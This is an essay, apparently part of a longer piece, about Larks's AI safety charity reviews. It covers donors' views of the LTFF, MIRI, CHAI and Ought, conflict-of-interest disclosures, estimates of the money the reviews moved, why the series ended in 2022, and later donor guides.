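The LTFF publishes no research, so Larks looked at who ran it and what it funded. Larks had been sceptical of the fund under its old management, partly because it mostly funded large organisations that donors could assess themselves. By 2019 four people ran it and funded many small projects that ordinary donors could not reach. Larks admired the long public explanations that one manager, Oliver Habryka, wrote for the grants.

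Larks sorted the grants by type, liking those for individual research, events and online platforms best, and was more doubtful about paying people to improve their skills. Larks's main objection was that more than a quarter of the money went to major organisations. The largest intended recipient in 2019 was the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning. The managers recommended giving it $300,000. Donors could give to such groups directly, so Larks called these grants a mild "tax" on people who had given to the LTFF to reach smaller projects.

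A reader of the 2020 review thought this was reasonable, and noted that the managers seemed to regard small projects as the fund's strength. But the reader would not mind if the fund sometimes decided that an established group could use the money best, as long as a meaningful share went to projects the reader would never have heard of. Larks wanted a fund to provide access to small projects, while the reader also wanted the managers' judgement. In 2020 the share going to large organisations rose to over a third, even though the managers had said they would continue to focus on small projects and individuals.

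Larks also criticised the managers in 2019 for resubmitting a grant after forum readers had attacked it. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which had to approve each grant, then rejected it. A fund manager replied that the resubmission was not a second endorsement, because logistical problems had delayed the Centre's decision until the next round. By 2021 Larks understood that the approval was largely a formality and was sorry to lose the check.

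The best evidence that the LTFF could use more money came in 2021, when it showed Larks applications it had narrowly rejected. Larks would have been happy to fund some of them. Larks also estimated that 85% of the money the LTFF granted that year had gone to projects Larks would have supported. When Larks asked organisations which other group donors should fund, the LTFF was by far the most common answer. Some of the organisations may have hoped for grants from it, but Larks thought most of the answers were sincere.

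But the fund was becoming less open. In 2020 it gave about 3% of its money to an anonymous PhD student. Larks thought this grant was sound, but worried that secrecy would weaken donors' oversight. In 2021 the fund let anyone apply anonymously. The total on its website was about eight months and $3.5 million out of date, and the site did not list its temporary managers. Larks concluded that donors had much less accurate information than before.

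Larks was more forgiving of the LTFF than of MIRI. The difference is defensible, because most of the fund's grants eventually became public and Larks had seen unpublished material about the recent ones. An ordinary donor in December 2021, however, had to rely on Larks's account of those recent grants.

### Location and policy

Since 2018 Larks had mildly preferred to fund groups outside the San Francisco Bay Area. Larks called the area very expensive and "dysfunctional both politically and socially", and said it attracted people who were strange in harmful ways, though this was less true of those doing useful AI research. Larks also thought it was bad for the field to gather in one place and that funders favoured projects near them. Baum reported that GCRI had gained a lot from working with people outside the usual centres. Larks conceded in 2020 that the Bay Area had good computer science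 departments.

The argument about cost adds little to the comparison, because high rents and salaries already raise a charity's budget and so lower its output per dollar. The arguments about concentration and funders' habits are separate and stronger, but they rarely changed Larks's choices. Larks picked CHAI, in Berkeley, three years in a row, and Ought, in San Francisco, in 2019.

Larks remained just as opposed to campaigning for AI regulation among the general public. In 2019 Larks wrote that nuclear power was the only case where scientists were fairly happy with strict safety rules, and that this was because many of the people who first raised the alarm were scientists. Baum answered that many nuclear scientists and engineers disliked the rules, and that genetic engineering was a better example of researchers accepting regulation. Baum also argued that experts could influence AI policy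 while voters paid it little attention, and that much of that policy concerned standards and coordination rather than restrictions. In 2020 Larks kept the nuclear example but added that regulation had basically ended progress in the industry.

Larks became warmer towards some groups that advised officials. In 2021 Larks described the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, as unusually skilful at connecting researchers with the British government. Larks also praised a report on Britain's preparations for extreme risks as more realistic than many earlier policy papers. But Larks still expected success to come from persuading AI researchers rather than politicians or voters.

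### Disputes over what to count

AI Impacts was hard to assess because it kept much of its research on web pages that it continually updated. Larks was looking for each year's new work, so he relied mainly on dated blog posts for the 2020 review and acknowledged that this was unfortunate. AI Impacts replied with a page listing its work from that year, which it considered more complete and representative, and admitted that its format was annoying. Larks added a link to the page but did not revise the assessment. Larks had a similar problem in 2019, because most of the group's effort had gone into research it had not yet published.

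Larks also left infra-Bayesianism out of the MIRI work covered in the 2020 and 2021 reviews. This research programme, which is linked to MIRI, studies how an agent can learn about a world too complex for it to model fully. Larks apologised in general terms for missing useful research, and said in 2021 that the review left out much good work on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion. The omission matters more for MIRI than it would for a group with many papers, because Larks was refusing to fund MIRI for lack of public evidence. But it probably did not change the decision, because Larks already thought the little that MIRI published was strong and objected to how much it kept private.

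Just after the 2020 review came out, MIRI announced that the secret research it had begun in 2017 had made too little progress and that it would change direction. A year later, Larks saw little reason to revise the assessment of MIRI, because Larks had never given that research much credit. MIRI's announcement supports Larks's caution, since a donor who had assumed the secret results were valuable would have been too optimistic.

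Readers of the 2021 review disagreed about Ought, which was now building Elicit, a research assistant that uses language models to help people search and summarise scientific papers. One reader could not see what this had to do with alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Ought's co-founder gave two answers:

- Elicit tests a possibly safer way to build powerful AI. It splits a question into steps that people can understand, such as finding papers, answering from each abstract and combining the answers. The alternative is to train a system on the whole task at once.
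- Elicit helps people who study AI and write policy to benefit from better models. Otherwise the benefits may go mainly to people with easily measured goals, such as getting clicks.

The first answer is more specific, but it depends on the step-by-step method working about as well as ordinary training, and Ought was still testing whether it did. The second could justify almost any good research tool. Larks thought that safety research is worth less if it also makes AI more powerful, and filed Ought's only paper in the 2021 review under "Capabilities".

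### Conflicts that Larks could not disclose

Larks's disclosures became less informative over the three years. The 2019 and 2020 reviews again mentioned the MIRI internship, the brief volunteering and Larks's donations. They left out the old job application to FHI and the lists of organisations where friends worked, which Larks had published in 2017 and 2018. The text still mentioned some relationships, such as Larks's familiarity with BERI's founder. Larks sent draft sections to 12 organisations in 2019 and 13 in 2020.

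In 2019 Larks refused, because of conflicts of interest, to evaluate two funders, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which mainly distributes money from the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn. In 2020 Larks no longer mentioned a conflict with SFF, but disclosed an indirect tie to Open Philanthropy through contract work. Despite this tie, Larks criticised Open Philanthropy, pointing out that over half of the PhD students who won its AI fellowships in 2018 had published nothing relevant to safety in the following two years.

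The 2021 review opened with a warning that Larks now had many conflicts of interest and could not disclose them all individually because of "another ethical constraint". Larks asked readers to assume that there might be a conflict with any organisation in the review. One reader objected that donors learn nothing from a warning that covers every organisation, and suggested labelling each conflict as mild or serious. Larks agreed that this would be much more useful and had written something like it in an earlier draft, but said that the constraint made it difficult even to reveal which organisations were involved.

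The warning was honest, but it meant readers could no longer use a check Larks had once recommended, giving more weight to groups where Larks had no friends. It also fell short of the standard Larks had applied to Open Philanthropy in 2016. Larks also noted that Open Philanthropy funded so much of the field that almost anyone able to assess it independently had taken its money or might want to.

Larks did correct factual errors about other people's conflicts of interest. The 2021 review said that BERI's board advised SFF, which gave BERI money. BERI's director replied that this was not strictly true and that the director had never taken part in SFF's decisions. Larks then corrected the text.

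### Flint on depth and growth

Alex Flint, who also writes about AI alignment, responded to the 2020 review with an essay about how to judge research. Flint most wanted to fund work with "depth", meaning technical work that improves people's understanding of how to build beneficial AI. Flint praised Larks for reading the papers rather than counting them. But Flint suspected that the papers in the review varied greatly in depth, and knew of no quick way to tell which had it. Even years later, Flint found it very hard to say which work from 2012 or 2018 had moved the field forward. If depth is that hard to judge, Larks's comparison of a single year's output may favor groups whose work is easy to appreciate quickly.

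Flint also rejected Larks's model of how the field would succeed. Larks thought that finding and solving interesting problems would attract new people, who would then find and solve more. Flint argued that growth normally makes deep work harder, as in large companies and codebases, because most people cannot ignore the clutter around them. He accepted that the field had to grow, but wanted it to aim for depth and treat growth as an unfortunate side effect.

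One reader thought the comparison with a company went too far, because researchers can ignore papers they don't need. A MIRI researcher had told this reader that they hardly read other people's work. The reader blamed the lack of deep work on the pressure to publish constantly, and thought the field should help people who already wanted to contribute. Flint agreed that it should, but distrusted attempts to attract people through prestige.

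Flint was also distressed that so many good research groups had no use for a small donor's money. After 20 years of work on alignment, the field had neither solved the problem nor found a way to turn large amounts of extra money into progress.

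## The reviews' influence on donors and what followed after 2021

Flint and the other commenters had clearly read the reviews carefully, but it is much harder to tell whether donors gave differently because of them. There is plenty of evidence that people noticed the reviews and thought well of them, but very little of it mentions a sum of money or a change of mind.

### Readers and prizes

In January 2018 the editors of the EA Newsletter, which went to 50,395 subscribers, recommended Larks's latest review and called "the 2017 version" the most upvoted EA Forum post of all time. They presumably meant the first review, from December 2016, since the one they were recommending had come out only weeks earlier. Giving Compass, a general website for donors, published part of Larks's 2017 conclusion, but its extract ended before the encoded decision.

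The 2018 review won first place and $999 in a monthly prize for forum posts run by the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). The voters were three moderators and the three users with the highest scores from other people's votes. CEA called the review an elegant summary of a complicated field. It liked that Larks suggested how to read the post, hid the conclusions and disclosed connections with the organisations. It also liked that readers could learn from the post even if they disagreed with Larks, but it did not say whether Larks had picked the right charities.

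Rohin Shah, whose newsletter summarised alignment research, wrote that anyone who wanted to donate in the field should read the 2020 review. Shah was then leaving CHAI, one of the charities Larks recommended.

The reviews probably reached donors most directly through Slate Star Codex's *A Maximally Lazy Guide To Giving To Charity In 2019* (2019), by the blogger Scott Alexander. Alexander explained how to find and decode Larks's conclusions. For readers who didn't want to do that, he linked to the donation page of the organisation the guide called Larks's top choice. Larks had chosen four organisations that year, so readers who only followed the link learned of just one of them and didn't see Larks's reasoning.

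Alexander did not adopt all of Larks's conclusions. In the same guide, Alexander suggested donating to MIRI, which Larks had just refused to fund for the second year in a row. Alexander wrote that MIRI gave people little to evaluate, so the decision to donate would depend on whether they trusted it, as Alexander did. One commenter quoted Larks's view that the ethics of the Foundational Research Institute were "quite misguided", and said that they themselves donated to the institute.

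### How much money the reviews moved

No public total appears to exist for donations that the reviews caused, and Larks did not have one either. In *Why isn't there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects?*, Eevee (2023) asked why work on the long-term future had no equivalent of GiveWell. Larks replied that it had never been clear how many people the reviews were helping. The reviews got a lot of votes, but so did posts that took much less effort. Some donors had said that they benefited or made decisions because of the reviews, sometimes years later, but they generally gave no figures. The highlight for Larks was a mention by DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, though Larks knew of nothing Suleyman had done as a result.

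Readers' comments are just as vague. One reader of *2016 AI Risk Literature Review and Charity Comparison*, who had been debating the same question, found the article "enormously helpful" but did not say where the money went.

*Relative Impact of the First 10 EA Forum Prize Winners* (NunoSempere, 2021) gives the only estimate of the reviews' influence on donations, a guess that the 2018 review moved between $100,000 and $1 million. The top of that range is more than MIRI raised in its 2018 fundraiser. One commenter found the estimate surprisingly high and asked what it was based on, and the answer was "Private info". NunoSempere called the exercise very speculative and later accepted that readers had found mistakes in about three of the ten evaluations, though not in the evaluation of Larks's review.

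NunoSempere also tried to work out how much good the money did:

- Larks got a third of the credit, because the donor and the charity were needed too.
- The credit might then fall by up to half. If the money would otherwise have gone to another AI safety group, the review added only the difference between the two groups. If the donor would otherwise have given nothing that year, it added much more.
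- The result was between 40 and 800 thousandths of a "particularly valuable paper", the unit NunoSempere used to compare projects.

The second step matters most because Larks wrote for people who had already chosen AI safety, many of whom would probably have given to some AI safety group anyway.

Evaluators with paid staff can better measure their influence on donors. Animal Charity Evaluators' *Highlights from Our 2024 Charity Evaluations AMA* reports that its recommendations influenced $8.5 million in donations in one year, and estimates that $3.7 million of this, less than half, would not otherwise have gone to those charities. Larks did not collect the data needed for a similar estimate.

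### Why Larks stopped

In August 2022, Larks (2022) announced in *Larks's Quick takes* that the series was ending, in case someone else wanted to continue it. The reviews took a lot of time, and Larks was busy and now had many conflicts of interest. Larks had also written them partly to stay involved in the community, and that involvement no longer seemed in doubt.

The remaining reason was that Open Philanthropy and FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founders were giving heavily to AI safety, had changed what a small donor could achieve. If these funders already supported a large organisation, a small gift to it would mostly free their money for something else, so it hardly mattered which of these organisations the donor chose. If they had turned a large organisation down, a donor who liked it was quite likely to be wrong. And if they had never heard of a small group, Larks probably couldn't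 help either.

This is a good argument against spending weeks on choosing between well-funded groups, but it assumes that large funders fill every funding gap worth filling. Open Philanthropy had sometimes left gaps on purpose, and Larks had liked some of the projects that the LTFF narrowly rejected in 2021, so a rejected project was not always a bad one. FTX collapsed in November 2022, less than three months after the announcement.

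NunoSempere suggested that Larks hire a research assistant, and thought the reviews could now do the most good by changing the minds of large funders. Ozzie Gooen, another forum user, thought the reviews might be more valuable than ever because so many more decisions depended on the field, although Larks's time was worth more too.

Larks posted the same notice on LessWrong in *Larks's Shortform*. One reader there said they had never cared about the donation advice but would miss the reviews as a way to catch up on research and as reading for beginners. Another had informally committed to taking over, and Larks advised publishing in mid-December, in time for the American giving season. The list of forum posts by Larks includes no review for 2022 or 2023. In July 2023 someone from Manifund, a website where donors fund projects directly, offered to pay for reviews of both years, so a lack of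 money does not seem to have been the obstacle.

### A survey of research without a ranking of charities

A successor to the research survey appeared in 2023, when Gavin Leech and a colleague published a "shallow review" of technical AI safety. Further editions followed in 2024 and 2025. The 2023 edition's main aim was to show researchers what everyone was working on and which projects had been renamed or dropped, rather than to direct donations, and it explicitly contrasted itself with Larks's reviews on this point.

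The review sorted the field by line of research rather than by organisation. Each entry explained how the work was supposed to help, then named some of the people, recent results, critics and funders. Any project qualified if the authors knew of it and at least one person had recently worked on it, so inclusion was not a recommendation. The review left out work on governance, which was much of what GCRI and CSER did.

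A donor could not easily use it to compare cost-effectiveness. Many entries had a question mark in place of a budget. Redwood Research's entire budget of $5.3 million appeared under two lines of work, with no indication of how much went to each. Larks's figures were rough, but they were for organisations that could accept a donation.

For readers who wanted to give, Gavin briefly suggested Manifund, the LTFF, the researcher training programme MATS or, for large sums, the grantmaker Lightspeed. All except MATS distribute money to other people's projects or help donors to do so.

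### Why nobody took over the comparison

Several people who answered Eevee's question thought AI safety was a poor fit for a charity evaluator. Gooen pointed out that a few funders supplied most of the money, that people able to evaluate charities preferred making grants or doing research, and that people in such a friendly field offered little candid criticism. Another commenter argued that evaluators work best when charities have track records and run stable programmes, and when good charities would otherwise go short of money. AI safety changed quickly, and its best groups would probably get funding anyway.

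Thomas Larsen, then a guest manager at the LTFF, was more hopeful and wanted to fund an evaluator if someone could do the job well. Larsen gave two examples of how an evaluator might compare very different projects by measuring them in "microdooms", or one-in-a-million reductions in the chance of an AI catastrophe.

For a campaign to regulate the training of the most advanced AI systems, Larsen guessed a 4% chance that the law would pass and a reduction in risk of one percentage point if it did. Multiplying these gives 400 microdooms. For a year's work by an average MATS researcher, Larsen supposed that the field had solved 1% of the alignment problem in 3,000 person-years, and that solving it all was half of what a good outcome required:

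0.5 × 0.01 ÷ 3,000 ≈ 1.7 microdooms

On these figures the campaign is worth about 240 years of research. Larsen called both estimates terrible but better than nothing, and noted that a badly designed law might make things worse by five percentage points. With that number, the campaign scores minus 2,000. A commenter replied that such wide uncertainty would make a final score misleading to donors who did not know the field well. The calculation is still useful because it shows that the most important guess is whether the law would help at all.

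### Guides for donors in 2025

Individual donors and small projects have produced newer guides, often with very different priorities from Larks's. Michael Dickens, in *Where I Am Donating in 2024* (2024), evaluated AI policy organisations and was most optimistic about campaigns for governments to pause or slow AI development. Larks had thought public campaigning for regulation was probably harmful.

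The closest thing to an annual successor is the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Big Nonprofits Post* and its follow-up, *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (2025). In both, Zvi looked mainly for groups that help to stop AI from killing everyone. Like Larks in the early reviews, Zvi valued agent foundations and other research outside the mainstream. But Zvi saw the highest value in groups that could improve the policies of governments and AI companies, whereas Larks expected progress to come mainly from persuading researchers.

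Larks and Zvi also differed about organisations that support other people's work. Larks had moved towards these by 2021, while Zvi put more weight on groups doing the work themselves, partly because other funders were likely to favour the supporting organisations. But Zvi acknowledged that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic might soon be able to give away a great deal of money, which would make it more useful to increase the number of good projects.

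Zvi advised readers to use their local knowledge to fund good people whom others did not know about. Larks, by contrast, had wanted analysts to keep some distance from the people they assessed. Local knowledge is most useful for the small, unknown groups that Larks's final notice said it could not help with. But a donor who relies on it will find it harder to tell good judgement from loyalty to a friend, and other donors cannot check.

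*GiveWell for AI safety*, the result of a week's attempt to build such an evaluator, dealt with finances more simply than Larks did, by identifying which organisations were actively seeking donations. It found six, most with fewer than ten full-time staff, and five of them had sought money on Manifund. The author was unsure how to rank the six, and questioned the common assumption that a project must be weak if the large funders have passed it over. Larks's estimates of reserves gave donors a better idea of how urgently an organisation needed money, but they depended on organisations' willingness to share their accounts.

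Some advisers now recommend funds more often than single charities. Giving What We Can's *2025 charity recommendations are in* (2025) explains that a charity's programmes can change faster than a fund's grantmaking. Giving What We Can dropped The Humane League, an animal charity, because nobody had re-evaluated it that year. By the same standard, Larks's recommendations are long out of date.

### What became of the organisations

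FHI closed in April 2024. Oxford's philosophy faculty had frozen FHI's hiring and fundraising in 2020, and in late 2023 it decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. Because of the freeze, FHI could not raise money when Larks wrote the 2021 review.

MIRI survived, but in January 2024 it announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research because it had concluded that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. A donor who gave in 2016 to support its mathematical research, and who shared Larks's doubts about public campaigning, might have objected to its work in 2024.

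CHAI, GCRI and the LTFF were all still operating in 2025. Donors who care only about AI can also give to the ARM Fund, whereas the LTFF supports work on other dangers too, such as engineered pandemics. The choice between the two funds matters less than it seems, because some applicants seek money from both, and a grant from one leaves the other with more to give to others. Ought's research assistant, Elicit, became a separate company in 2023.

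None of this shows which donations were good. FHI's papers remained after the institute closed, and its dispute with the faculty is weak evidence about the quality of its research. CHAI already had ample money at the end of 2021, so its survival is very unlikely to have depended on small donors. A group can also deserve support for one project and close when that project is finished.

Larks refused to fund MIRI's secret research because donors could not see the work, and did not predict that it would fail. The research later made too little progress, and NunoSempere thought the refusal looked right in hindsight. But that outcome is not enough to judge the refusal, because research that is unlikely to succeed can be worth funding even if it fails, and a donor would also need to know what the same money achieved elsewhere.

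NunoSempere's attempt to work this out shows how difficult it is. Larks's preferred organisation in 2018 had spent about $3 million to produce the equivalent of 12 papers or projects, or $250,000 each. But NunoSempere guessed that everything else the organisation did, such as training researchers and learning from dead ends, was worth between 2 and 20 times as much as the papers. On that estimate, the papers made up between a twenty-first and a third of the value donors had paid for.
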